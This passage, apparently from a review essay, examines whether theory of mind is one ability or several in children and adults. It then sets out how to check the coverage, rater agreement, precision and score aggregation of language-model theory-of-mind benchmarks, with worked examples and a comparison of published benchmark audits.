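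The evidence is less clear when researchers follow children to a later age. In *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind*, Osterhaus, Sodian and colleagues (2026) tested 203 German four-year-olds on their understanding of other people's knowledge and false beliefs. They tested most of the children again at five and a half, adding a second-order story. At seven and a half, the 158 remaining children took only harder tests, which covered second-order beliefs, third-order beliefs and a double bluff.

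If these tests all measure one ability, children who are ahead at four should tend to stay ahead, but this tendency was weak. Scores at four correlated at 0.31 with scores at five and a half and at 0.29 with scores at seven and a half. The correlation between the two later ages was just 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Osterhaus and colleagues also used a statistical method to sort the children into a proficient and a less proficient group at each age. Nearly half of the children in the proficient group at five and a half were in the less proficient group two years later, when the tests were harder. The researchers conclude that early understanding provides a foundation, but that children later need the new insight that people can have beliefs about beliefs.

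This may be right, but the evidence for a break is not strong. The three tests at seven and a half had a combined reliability of only 0.47, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The children also did better on third-order beliefs (76%) than on second-order beliefs (65%), although the third-order story has an extra layer. This suggests that the scores depended heavily on how each question was asked. The division into two groups is doubtful too. Osterhaus and colleagues chose the number of groups using AIC, a criterion that balances a model's fit against its complexity. They also report BIC, which penalizes complexity more, and a single group did better on it at every age.

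### Why weak correlations are ambiguous

The best-known evidence against a single ability comes from Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*. They gave varied sets of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults, and found very weak correlations between scores on different tests in all three groups. Among the adults, according to Montgomery and colleagues, they ranged from −0.115 to 0.125.

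Montgomery and colleagues object that Warnell and Redcay chose their tests for variety, not to check a particular theory about which ones belong together, and did not allow for differences in the adults' language skills. Montgomery and colleagues therefore gave five tests to 207 students with an average age of 19, and also measured their vocabulary and executive function. Three of the tests were the Strange Stories, the eyes test and a false-belief test with many layers of belief. In the fourth, the animation test, students watched triangles move and described what was happening, and the researchers scored how much they mentioned thoughts and feelings. The fifth was a four-item questionnaire about the students' own ability to take other people's perspectives. The table gives the correlations.

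| | Strange Stories | False belief | Animations | Eyes test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 0.27 | | | |
| Animations | 0.18 | 0.19 | | |
| Eyes test | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 | |
| Questionnaire | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.03 |

Nine of the ten correlations are below 0.2. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is not a single ability, but they add that their tests were not very reliable and that this may have weakened the correlations.

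A standard formula gives the size of this effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, measurement error halves the correlation between them, so a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3. Even two tests of the same ability would have a correlation of only 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.3 could therefore mean that two abilities are only loosely related, or that they are closely related but the tests are unreliable.

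The formula can also be reversed to estimate what a correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable. Yeung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the Strange Stories and a test that uses picture stories. The tests' average reliabilities were 0.68 and 0.65, so the corrected correlation is 0.42 / √(0.68 × 0.65), or about 0.63. That is a big increase, but most of the correlations they corrected were smaller to begin with. Among the eight most popular tests for adults, 18 of 27 correlations reached their threshold of 0.19 before correction, and 21 did afterwards. They conclude that unreliable tests can't fully explain the weak correlations.

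In the students' results, the eyes test had a correlation of 0.08 with the Strange Stories. Yeung and colleagues give an average reliability of 0.68 for both tests, and correcting for this would raise the correlation only to about 0.12. Montgomery and colleagues used a short version of the eyes test, which was probably less reliable. But for a true correlation of 0.6 to appear as 0.08, both tests would need a reliability of around 0.13, which would make them almost useless.

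Chance also affects the correlations. With about 200 people, an observed correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value between about −0.06 and 0.22, before any correction for reliability. Most studies are smaller, and their results vary widely. Yeung and colleagues list several studies that compared the eyes test with the Imposing Memory Test, which asks about stories with many layers of thoughts. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.42, so a single study could suggest that the tests were unrelated or that they were fairly closely related.

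Many tests for adults are too easy, which also produces weak correlations. But Warnell and Redcay report that scores varied widely on all their tests, so this probably doesn't explain their findings.

The correction needs a reliability figure for each test, and Beaudoin and colleagues found none for most of the 220 measures for children. It also corrects only for random error, which lowers correlations. When two tests both require a lot of reading, good readers will do better on both, and the correlation will be too high.

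For this reason, strong correlations are ambiguous too. In *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, 89 people took the eyes test and read two kinds of story. Eyes-test scores had a correlation of 0.42 with scores on stories about mental states, and 0.35 with scores on stories about physical events, which involve no mental states. Much of the overlap between the eyes test and the mental-state stories may therefore come from language, general ability or age, since the study combined children and adults, rather than from a shared theory of mind. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, raises the same concern about the field as a whole, citing evidence that theory-of-mind tests may be related to general cognitive ability.

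### Which tests belong together

Tests may also fail to correlate because some of them don't measure theory of mind. In 2020, Quesque and Rossetti proposed that a proper test must require a person to represent somebody else's mental state and to keep it separate from their own. They judged that false-belief tasks and the Strange Stories meet both requirements, but that the eyes test and the animations do not, because people can pass them by recognizing an expression or a type of movement.

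Other critics think the concept itself is the problem. Schaafsma and colleagues argued in 2015 that researchers should break theory of mind into more basic processes and then rebuild the concept from those. Happé, Cook and Bird pointed out in 2017 that researchers hadn't agreed on which processes are involved in understanding other people or how those processes depend on one another. If these critics are right, we should expect weak correlations, because researchers have given one name to tests that require different things. But their arguments don't show which tests belong together.

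Montgomery and colleagues used their students' results to check Quesque and Rossetti's proposal, which predicts that the Strange Stories and the false-belief test will go together, and that the eyes test and the animations will not go with them. As predicted, the stories and the false-belief test had the highest correlation of any pair, and this correlation hardly changed after the researchers allowed for vocabulary, executive function and social background. The eyes test did not go with them, as predicted, but a factor analysis put the animations in the same group as those two tests.

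Montgomery and colleagues suggest that these three tests all involve narrative. People have to follow a character through a series of events and explain what the character does, even when the character is a triangle. About a fifth of the students, for example, described one of the films as the prank in which someone knocks on a door and runs away. The eyes test, by contrast, has no story. The idea is plausible, but the correlations behind it are only 0.18 to 0.27. The analysis also produced a second factor that made no sense, in which people who did better on the eyes test rated themselves lower on the questionnaire.

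Larger studies of children have also found several factors. Osterhaus, Koerber and Sodian (2016), in *Scaling of Advanced Theory‐of‐Mind Tasks*, tested samples of 82, 466 and 402 children of primary-school age. The results ruled out a single scale and pointed to three factors:

- social reasoning, which included higher-order false beliefs, the Strange Stories and the eyes test
- reasoning about ambiguity, such as understanding that people can interpret the same thing differently
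- recognizing when someone has broken a social norm, as in a faux pas

These factors do not match the categories in ATOMS. The social reasoning factor combines beliefs with non-literal communication and includes the eyes test, which ATOMS leaves out. ATOMS puts both the faux pas test and the Strange Stories under non-literal communication, but here they belong to different factors. ATOMS is still a good list of what a test might ask about, but its categories may not be a reliable guide to which questions measure the same ability.

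The three factors are related, though. Osterhaus and colleagues describe a later study of children aged five to eight in which scores on basic theory-of-mind tasks correlated with all three, even after the researchers controlled for language skills and self-control. This is what one would expect if theory of mind consisted of several related abilities.

Yeung and colleagues cite studies that found only one factor, a single underlying ability, in early childhood, middle childhood and adolescence. The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. A factor can appear only if researchers include tests of it, so a set of similar stories is likely to produce one factor and a more varied set is likely to produce several.

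*Assessing the construct validity of a theory of mind battery* (Salhi, Lancelot and colleagues, 2023) describes two other ways that researchers often divide theory of mind. One separates thoughts from feelings, and the other separates simple inferences from complex ones. Brain research gives some support to the first division. Schurz and colleagues (2021) combined the results of many brain-imaging studies of adults and grouped the tasks by the brain activity they produced. According to Montgomery and colleagues, some tasks were mainly cognitive and others mainly emotional, while the animations fell in between.

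Brain imaging also provides evidence that the parts have something in common, since economic games, stories about false beliefs and stories about moral intentions all activate the same brain region. But one region can contribute to many skills, so this does not prove that the tasks require the same ability.

The evidence on children best fits a family of related abilities. A single ability can't easily explain the three factors, and if the skills were completely unrelated, early scores wouldn't predict later ones, even weakly. The evidence on adults is closer to what we would expect if "theory of mind" were a loose label for unrelated skills, but it comes largely from tests that are too easy or not very reliable. Neither body of evidence is enough to justify using one test in place of the rest.

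### Whether language models have the same structure

Even if psychologists settled the question for humans, the answer might not apply to language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system might reach human-like judgements using internal representations that are nothing like a person's. Researchers who tested models on CogToM, a broad benchmark, found that the models' results for some abilities reversed the order in which children acquire them.

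In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind as for pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. ATOMS includes part of pragmatics as non-literal communication, one of its seven categories, so they were also asking whether that category is separate from the others.

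They first compared the scores of 48 openly available models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.68, far higher than most correlations between such tests in human adults. But the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does. Larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so the differences in size could themselves produce a correlation, as differences in age could if toddlers and teenagers were tested together. Many of the models were also closely related, such as two versions of the same model, so they provide less evidence than 48 unrelated models would.

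Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to allow for this. They controlled for each model's size and whether it had received extra training to follow instructions or suit users' preferences. A model's theory-of-mind score still predicted its pragmatics score better than its results on two tests of basic language ability did. Those tests cover grammar and whether one sentence follows from another, but not general reasoning, which could help a model with both theory of mind and pragmatics.

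The researchers also labelled the theory-of-mind datasets with ATOMS categories, partly using labels from earlier work. These categories helped predict a model's accuracy on a dataset, and the percepts category helped most. This shows that some categories are harder for models than others, but not that they are separate abilities. For example, long division is harder than addition, but people who are good at one are usually good at the other.

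To look for shared machinery more directly, Tsvilodub and colleagues ran an experiment on 20 of the models:

1. They gave a model stories that require reasoning about minds and similar stories that don't. In one of the second kind, a printed bus timetable is out of date, much like the false photograph in Bloom and German's argument.
2. They identified the internal units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, choosing no more than 1% of all units.
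3. They switched these units off and tested the model again.
4. For comparison, they switched off the same number of units that had responded almost identically to both kinds of story.

Switching off the units that responded to minds lowered the models' scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and lowered them more than switching off the comparison units did. This is better evidence than a correlation that the two abilities share machinery, because the researchers changed something inside the models and observed the effect. But the difference was small. On the scale of their statistical analysis, theory-of-mind performance fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than with the comparison units switched off.

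The results were also uneven. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing which units to switch off, and only those based on stories about beliefs or economic games clearly did more damage than the comparison. Units chosen with stories about irony and deceit did not, although these stories are the closest to pragmatics, a result the researchers call puzzling. They also found no clear drop in basic language ability, but couldn't show that pragmatics had suffered more than basic language.

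The shared units may not be specific to reasoning about minds. Some of them also mattered for entity tracking, the ability to follow objects as their situation changes, and switching them off hurt entity tracking about as much as it hurt theory of mind and pragmatics. In the Sally-Anne story, a model has to track the objects before it can work out what Sally believes. Many of the theory-of-mind datasets consisted of false-belief tasks like this one, so the experiment may have found a general ability to follow a story. All the datasets were in English, and the models, from families such as Llama and Qwen 2.5, are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

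Even with a correlation of 0.68 between theory-of-mind and pragmatics scores, individual models can be much better at one than the other. Estimating a model's pragmatics score from its theory-of-mind score would reduce the typical error by only about 27%, compared with guessing the average for all models. The differences within theory of mind can also be large, as GPT-4o mini's uneven results on ToMATO showed. A benchmark that tests the parts separately can reveal such differences, and if the scores turn out to be similar, the only drawback is some extra testing.

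## How to check a benchmark's coverage

To score the parts of theory of mind separately, evaluators first have to define them and identify which ones a benchmark tests. Ying and colleagues argue that developers should do this before writing any questions. They recommend starting from a "meta-theory", an explicit account of what the ability being tested is and is not, what parts it has, and how performance on each part should change when, for example, a task gets harder or information is missing.

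Several developers built theory of mind benchmarks mainly or entirely from the Sally-Anne task, and some researchers then claimed that theory of mind had emerged in language models. Psychologists designed the task to detect a milestone in children's development, not to measure the whole ability. They had 220 measures of theory of mind to choose from by 2020.

Many of those measures overlap, but a benchmark with only false-belief tasks would still leave out most of the shorter list of 36 single sub-abilities in ATOMS.

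Other AI benchmarks have similar problems. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61% of the benchmarks, the thing being measured had several parts. Bean and colleagues advise developers to measure such parts separately and state which aspects they left out.

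### Too little and too much

Content validity is the extent to which a test's questions represent all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure (the construct). Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test misses important parts of the construct. For example, a test of anxiety might ask about a racing heart but not about worried thoughts. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct affects the scores. The *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, use the same two terms.

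Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. A very long story makes a false-belief question harder for a model that understands beliefs but loses track of events. The question becomes easier if the plot is famous and the model saw the answer in training. Messick thought that every test is to some degree both too narrow and affected by irrelevant variance. A benchmark can therefore be too narrow and too easy at once, and checking its coverage helps only with the narrowness.

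A benchmark can produce consistent scores while missing much of the construct it is meant to measure, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, points out. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls this problem "domain undersampling" and gives the example of using one moral dilemma to represent all ethical reasoning. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help, because even ten thousand Sally-Anne stories would give a very precise score for false belief but no information about desires.

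### Starting from the claim

Messick held that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same questions can be enough to support one claim but not another, so a coverage check has to begin by identifying the claim the score is meant to support.

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 700 are about beliefs, 150 about emotions, 100 about intentions and 50 about knowledge. If its developers say only that it measures how well models reason about beliefs, only the 700 belief questions need checking, and the lack of questions about desires doesn't matter. If they say it measures theory of mind, they need a list of everything theory of mind includes.

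ATOMS is the obvious list to start from, but using it involves some decisions, including where theory of mind ends. Messick gives an example from mathematics, where skill at communicating ideas may be irrelevant in a test of knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, ATOMS leaves out the recognition of facial expressions, but someone testing whether a robot can understand people at home might reasonably include it. Either choice is defensible if the developers explain it.

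Another decision is how finely to divide the list. With only seven categories, the 700 belief questions all fall under one entry, even if every one is about an object that moves while someone is away. Dividing the list into the 36 sub-abilities would show how little of belief such questions cover. It makes sense to merge the four sub-abilities that involve first-order false belief, which leaves 33 entries.

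Merging categories can also hide gaps. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adapted ATOMS to group questions from nine existing benchmarks. It put desires, intentions and goals in one group and left out one benchmark's questions about percepts. These were practical choices for comparing models across benchmarks. But under this grouping, the invented benchmark would appear to cover desires, because its 100 questions about intentions would count toward the combined group.

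Chung and colleagues also added a group that ATOMS doesn't have, for applying a mental state rather than attributing one. For example, a question tests application if it asks where Sally will look instead of what she believes. This group overlaps with the others, since people can apply beliefs, desires or emotions. Developers who care about the difference could divide each cell into attribution and application.

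They should settle the list before they count any questions. Otherwise it's tempting to drop the entries that the benchmark happens to miss.

### Labelling the questions

Next, two people independently decide which part or parts of the list each question tests. One person's judgement isn't enough, because two teams can have good reasons for putting the same questions in different categories, as happened with the faux pas benchmark.

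The raters need a rule for questions that involve several mental states, such as the one about Ella the elephant and her drink. Beaudoin and colleagues' rule of one category per test keeps the counting simple but loses information. Chung and colleagues let a question belong to several groups but count it only once in its benchmark's total. A reasonable compromise is to record one main target, in this case Ella's emotion, to show what the benchmark asks about, and to list her desire and her false belief separately to show what else a model needs in order to answer.

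When questions can have several labels, it can be hard to tell which ability a low score reflects. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a project that rated nearly 20,000 benchmark questions for the mental abilities they demand. Demanding questions tended to need many abilities at once, so the ratings for different abilities rose and fell together, which made the abilities hard to separate. If all the questions about desires also require beliefs and emotions, a low score for desires could reflect a weakness in any of the three. A benchmark therefore needs some questions for each part of theory of mind that require little else.

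ATOMS labels also work better for whole tasks than for single statements. Bawatneh and colleagues call ATOMS a "coverage scaffold" but didn't think it provided ready-made labels for the individual beliefs in OmniToM. For example, "Bob thinks Alice is relieved" is a belief about an emotion, and a single category can't cover both the belief and the emotion. Their seven labels therefore record what a belief is about separately from its other features.

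Control questions should have their own label and stay out of the coverage count. Including them in the score can change which model comes out ahead. Chung and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with Jev, a model designed to choose between fixed options. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, Jev scored 73.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 71.6%. Without the control questions, GPT-3.5 led 70.9% to 69.1%.

Once both raters have finished, and before they discuss their disagreements, they should calculate how often they agreed. The raw percentage can be misleading when most questions belong to one category, because two careless raters who nearly always write "beliefs" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

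κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each rater gives one main label per question and uses the four labels in the proportions of the invented benchmark. If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 52.5% of the questions (0.70² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²). If the real raters agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525), or about 0.68. That is just below 0.70, the minimum Beaudoin and colleagues applied to people scoring children's answers. If questions can have several labels, the raters can calculate a separate kappa for each label, based on whether each rater used it.

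Even experts find it hard to reach high agreement. Bean and colleagues had 46 papers reviewed twice, and the reviewers' average agreement was 0.52 on a statistic similar to kappa. Low agreement may mean the raters need better instructions or the categories are unclear. Publishing the disputed questions would let readers see which of these is the problem.

Language models can label questions much faster than people can, but their ratings can vary by model. In the workplace project, GPT-4o gave higher ratings than Gemini 3 for cognitive flexibility and lower ratings for semantic memory. Chung and colleagues used an AI agent to help review the labels of 730 questions but said this did not replace independent human validation. If a model does the labelling, two people should still label a random sample so that the developers can report how well the model's labels agree with the human labels.

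### Counting the questions

The simplest summary of the labels is breadth:

breadth = cells covered / cells listed

The invented benchmark covers four of the seven categories, so its breadth is 4/7, or 0.57. Adding one question about desires would raise this to 5/7, but one question would provide almost no information, so developers should set a minimum number of questions for a cell to count as covered.

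Breadth ignores how the questions are divided between the cells. A second measure, evenness, takes this into account:

evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln K

Here p is the share of the questions in each cell, K is the number of cells on the list, and Σ means adding up over all the cells. An empty cell adds nothing. Evenness is 1 when every cell has the same number of questions and 0 when one cell has them all. For the invented benchmark, the top of the formula is 0.914 and ln 7 is 1.946, so evenness is 0.47. K should include all seven cells, because counting only the four covered ones would raise evenness to 0.66 by leaving out the three that the benchmark misses.

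The same formula works for the tests that Beaudoin and colleagues reviewed. Excluding the comprehensive measures, the seven categories contain 195 measures, with an evenness of about 0.96. Evenness is about 0.79 for the number of studies that used each category, counting a study once for every category it tested. The difference measures how strongly psychologists have favoured the belief tests.

An evenness of 0.79 may sound fairly high for a field in which beliefs account for 47% of these uses, and intentions and non-literal communication together account for 5%. Evenness can stay high when one category dominates, as long as several others have a reasonable share. It's convenient for comparing two benchmarks, but it can't replace the list of counts.

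### Choosing the target

Judging coverage by evenness assumes that every cell should have the same number of questions. Developers may have good reasons to want a different distribution, so they should set a target share of questions for each cell and compare the actual share with it.

How often researchers have studied each part is a poor basis for setting targets. On that basis, beliefs would get 47% of the questions and intentions less than 3%. Those shares reflect how convenient the false-belief task is, how popular one scale became and which ages the review covered, not how much each part matters in social life. A benchmark that copied them would repeat the gaps in past research. Beaudoin and colleagues treat the concentration on beliefs as a limitation and hope that their inventory will encourage broader tests.

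Messick suggests choosing tasks by their "functional importance". This can mean what people do in the area being tested or what distinguishes experts from everyone else. The two may give different weights. To test an assistant that handles customer complaints, developers could label a sample of real conversations and count how often the assistant needed to work out what a customer wanted, knew or felt. They might find that second-order beliefs rarely came up. They might also find that the best human staff stood out by noticing when a polite customer was angry, which would justify including more questions about hidden emotions than their frequency alone would.

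It's much less clear what to sample for a general claim about theory of mind. Equal weights are a reasonable default, mainly because they are easy to understand and don't depend on past research habits. Developers who prefer other weights can report the results both ways.

Many benchmarks have no coverage target. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of the benchmarks they reviewed took all their questions from data that happened to be available, and another 27% took some. They recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, in which developers decide how many questions each cell should have and then sample within it. They add that a small, well-designed set of questions can be more valid than a large one.

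The next table compares the invented benchmark with an equal target of 143 questions per category. It also gives an invented model's accuracy.

| Category | Questions | Target | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 700 | 143 | 90% | 1.1 points |
| Emotions | 150 | 143 | 85% | 2.9 points |
| Intentions | 100 | 143 | 80% | 4.0 points |
| Knowledge | 50 | 143 | 50% | 7.1 points |
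| Desires | 0 | 143 | Unknown | – |
| Percepts | 0 | 143 | Unknown | – |
| Non-literal communication | 0 | 143 | Unknown | – |

The three empty rows belong in the table above because a reader who saw only the first four would have no reason to ask about desires. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) also keeps untested categories in its list. Public benchmarks tested only 24 of the 41 kinds of work activity on a standard list, and the paper kept the other 17, mostly physical and managerial, because their absence was "itself a finding".

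### How precise is each score?

The standard error in the last column shows roughly how far a score is likely to be from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a cell with n questions and an accuracy of a, it is:

standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n)

With 25 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 96%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

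The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If 25 questions cover only five stories, with five questions each, a model that misreads one story may get all five questions about it wrong, so the real uncertainty will usually be larger than the formula gives. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A benchmark that covers more sub-abilities therefore needs more questions to measure each one precisely. Spreading 1,000 questions over 36 sub-abilities would leave about 28 for each, enough to detect a very low score but not a modest weakness. A standard error of 4 percentage points at 80% accuracy would take 100 questions per sub-ability, or 3,600 in all. Messick describes a similar conflict between depth and breadth in tests for people, who have limited time. Fatigue doesn't limit how many questions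 a model can answer, so the main constraint for AI developers is the work of writing and checking good questions. Developers who can't produce 3,600 could report precise scores for the seven categories and treat the sub-ability scores as rough indications.

### What the overall score hides

The invented model answers 86.25% of the 1,000 questions correctly. This pooled score weights every question equally, so belief questions carry 70% of the weight. Weighting the four tested categories equally instead lowers the score to 76.25%.

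The pooled score shows little of the model's weakness on knowledge questions. Even if the model got all of them wrong, its pooled score would fall only to 83.75%. Messick notes that in ordinary total scores, too, good results on some skills compensate for poor results on others. As a real example, *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a mathematics benchmark in which the overall score was 54% but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%.

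The choice of average can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model scores 84% on beliefs and 85% on each of the other three categories. Its pooled score is 84.3%, about two points below the first model's, but its category average is 84.75%, more than eight points above the first model's. The second model is the better choice for work that often depends on tracking who knows what, but a leaderboard of pooled scores would rank it below the first.

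The category average depends heavily on small cells, which makes it less precise. In the invented benchmark, its standard error is 2.2 points, compared with about 1 point for the pooled score, because only 50 knowledge questions determine a quarter of it. Adding knowledge questions would fix this.

No averaging method can make up for the three untested categories. The four known accuracies add up to 305. If the model scored 0% on the other three, its seven-category average would be 305/7, or 43.6%. If it scored 100% on all three, the average would be 605/7, or 86.4%. These extremes are unlikely. For example, if the missing questions had four options each, guessing alone would produce about 25% in each category and raise the lower figure to about 54%. But the range would still be very wide, and the benchmark's results can't narrow it.

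The pooled score of 86.25% is almost at the top of this range. For the seven-category average to be that high, the model would need to average 99.6% on desires, percepts and non-literal communication, which the benchmark doesn't test. So a reader who takes 86.25% as a measure of theory of mind as a whole, with all seven categories weighted equally, is unknowingly assuming that the model is almost perfect on those three.

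### Does every benchmark need to cover everything?

Developers could object that full coverage is unnecessary. A benchmark that tests one thing well is useful, and requiring every team to cover seven categories would probably produce many shallow tests.

A benchmark that makes a narrow claim should not be marked down for omitting concepts irrelevant to that claim. A mathematics benchmark, for example, doesn't need to cover football. In a rough illustration from outside theory of mind, Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge which of more than 45,000 concepts were relevant to each of ten benchmarks. It judged between 5% and 35% of them relevant, depending on the benchmark.

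A narrow claim needs a shorter list, but the developers still have to check coverage against it. For a benchmark of false-belief reasoning, they should vary how the false belief arises, include some characters whose beliefs are true, and either include second-order questions or say that they left them out. They should also give the benchmark a narrow name and report its headline score as, for example, "89% on first-order false beliefs about location" rather than "89% on theory of mind", which such a benchmark can't support.

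Several narrow benchmarks could together cover the whole ability. Checking this means applying the same list to the whole set, because ten teams working separately may all test beliefs. It also means allowing for differences in format. If the belief questions have two options and the emotion questions have four, a model that guesses will appear twice as good at beliefs. The existing benchmarks may still leave gaps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a framework for comparing AI systems with the full range of human mental abilities, reports large gaps in benchmarks of social cognition, attention, learning and the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

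### Are tests for young children the right yardstick for machines?

Beaudoin and colleagues built ATOMS from tests for children under six, so it may not suit language models. A model may do well on second-order beliefs and fail at something no psychologist has thought to test because every toddler can do it. Ying and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say it is an open question whether human-based accounts of an ability transfer to AI at all, and they want researchers to check whether the parts of an ability relate to each other in models as they do in people. They also limit their advice to benchmarks of human-like abilities, since a system that predicts protein structures, for example, doesn't need to resemble a person.

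A coverage list describes what a model has to understand, not how the model works. The model has to understand humans, who want things, misunderstand each other and hide their feelings. If a company says that its assistant understands users, the list should include desires even if the assistant has none and never went through the stages of childhood. The order in which children acquire these abilities matters much less, and there is no reason to weight the questions by it.

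The age limit is a more serious weakness, because most people who use AI systems are six or older. ATOMS works better as a minimum than as a complete list. Developers can use the tests for older children and adults to add what it lacks, such as persuasion and double bluffs.

Bohacek and colleagues take their list of concepts from the model instead of a human taxonomy. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They run a benchmark's text through the model and measure how active each concept is compared with the average concept. A value of 1 means average coverage, and a value close to zero across a whole set of benchmarks means the concept is missing.

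They tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ten well-known benchmarks, including Social IQa. Discussion of English Premier League football was among the most heavily covered concepts. They found 314 concepts missing, about 1% of the total. Some of the least covered concepts concerned the AI's own role, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user asks it to play a character, which a taxonomy based on tests for preschoolers would not have included.

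The method usefully supplements a list like ATOMS but can't replace it. An active concept may be mentioned in a question without being tested. For example, a story about a funeral could activate the concept of sadness even if the question asks where the funeral took place. Bohacek and colleagues also point out that the method can find gaps only for concepts that the autoencoder represents. If a model had no concept of a faux pas, the method would not reveal that the benchmark didn't test for it.

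## What existing benchmarks cover and what wider coverage shows

Three teams have sorted AI benchmarks into the seven ATOMS categories. Ma and colleagues sorted 21 benchmarks in 2023, and Chen and colleagues sorted 13 in their 2025 survey. Both teams published a table with a tick for each category a benchmark covers. The next table totals those ticks and repeats, for comparison, the shares of psychology studies that Beaudoin and colleagues found.

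| Category | Benchmarks in the 2023 audit (of 21) | Benchmarks in the 2025 survey (of 13) | Psychology studies of young children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 10 | 13 | 75.5% |
| Intentions | 11 | 5 | 4.3% |
| Emotions | 5 | 2 | 23.9% |
| Percepts | 5 | 3 | 11.7% |
| Desires | 4 | 4 | 21.4% |
| Knowledge | 3 | 2 | 19.6% |
| Non-literal communication | 3 | 1 | 3.6% |

The benchmarks on the 2023 list mostly cover beliefs and intentions. Six cover a single category, and none covers more than three. Every benchmark on the 2025 list covers beliefs, and five cover nothing else. Only ToMBench covers more than four categories.

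The two lists share just three benchmarks: ToMi, Hi-ToM and MindGames, which turns logic puzzles into text. The differences between the columns therefore mostly reflect what each team was looking for. Ma and colleagues included cartoons, simulated worlds and multiplayer games, while Chen and colleagues concentrated on stories.

AI benchmarks and psychological studies differ most in how often they test the understanding of intentions. More than half of the benchmarks on the 2023 list cover intentions, compared with about one in 23 studies of young children. A likely reason is that intentions are easier to test in AI models than in toddlers. A programmer who builds a simulated agent knows its goal and can ask a model to infer it from the agent's movements, while a psychologist studying toddlers has to stage a failed action or measure where the child looks. Six of the 11 intention benchmarks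 use simulated worlds or cartoons. The counts also depend on definitions. Chen and colleagues counted the "goals" in two household-video benchmarks as intentions, and without those two, only three of their 13 benchmarks would cover intentions.

The counts for emotions and non-literal communication are low partly because Ma and colleagues mainly included benchmarks that explicitly target theory of mind or hidden mental states. They point out that researchers have studied emotion and figurative language thoroughly in dialogue systems, but have rarely mentioned theory of mind.

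The third audit, *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025), reviewed 58 papers and doubled the 2023 table to 42 entries. It found that most of the work still concerned false beliefs. Of the 49 papers that ran experiments on language models, only five used anything besides text, and only 17 compared the models with people.

### Why the audits disagree

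Researchers have classified other benchmarks in different ways too, not just the faux pas benchmark. The next table compares two of the audits with the labels Chung and colleagues gave individual questions when they pooled nine benchmarks for Jev-ToM. The table leaves out control questions.

| Benchmark | Chen and colleagues | Sarıtaş and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | Beliefs | Beliefs, knowledge | 1,446 questions on knowledge, 227 on beliefs |
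| OpenToM | Beliefs, intentions, emotions | The same, plus desires and percepts | 2,384 on beliefs, 149 on goals, desires and intentions |
| BigToM | Beliefs, desires, percepts | The same | 400 on beliefs, 200 on applying mental states |
| SimpleToM | Beliefs, desires, knowledge, percepts | Not listed | 297 on knowledge, 594 on applying mental states |

The biggest disagreement between audits is over FANToM, the benchmark of conversations that people leave and rejoin. One audit classifies it as a pure belief benchmark, but 86% of the FANToM questions labelled in another are about who knows what. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a person who missed part of a conversation lacks knowledge and may also have a false belief.

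The entries for BigToM differ for another reason. Its stories mention what characters want and perceive, and Chen and colleagues gave it ticks for desires and percepts because it "incorporates" them. Chung and colleagues looked at the questions, and none of those they used is about what a character wants or sees. A tick can therefore mean only that a mental state appears in the story, which is much weaker evidence of coverage than a question about it. Some of the other differences may exist because Chung and colleagues used only part of each benchmark.

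Ticks also don't show how many questions a benchmark has on each component. OpenToM has the same tick for intentions as for beliefs, although belief questions outnumber those on goals, desires and intentions combined by 16 to one.

### A test of every category on a small map

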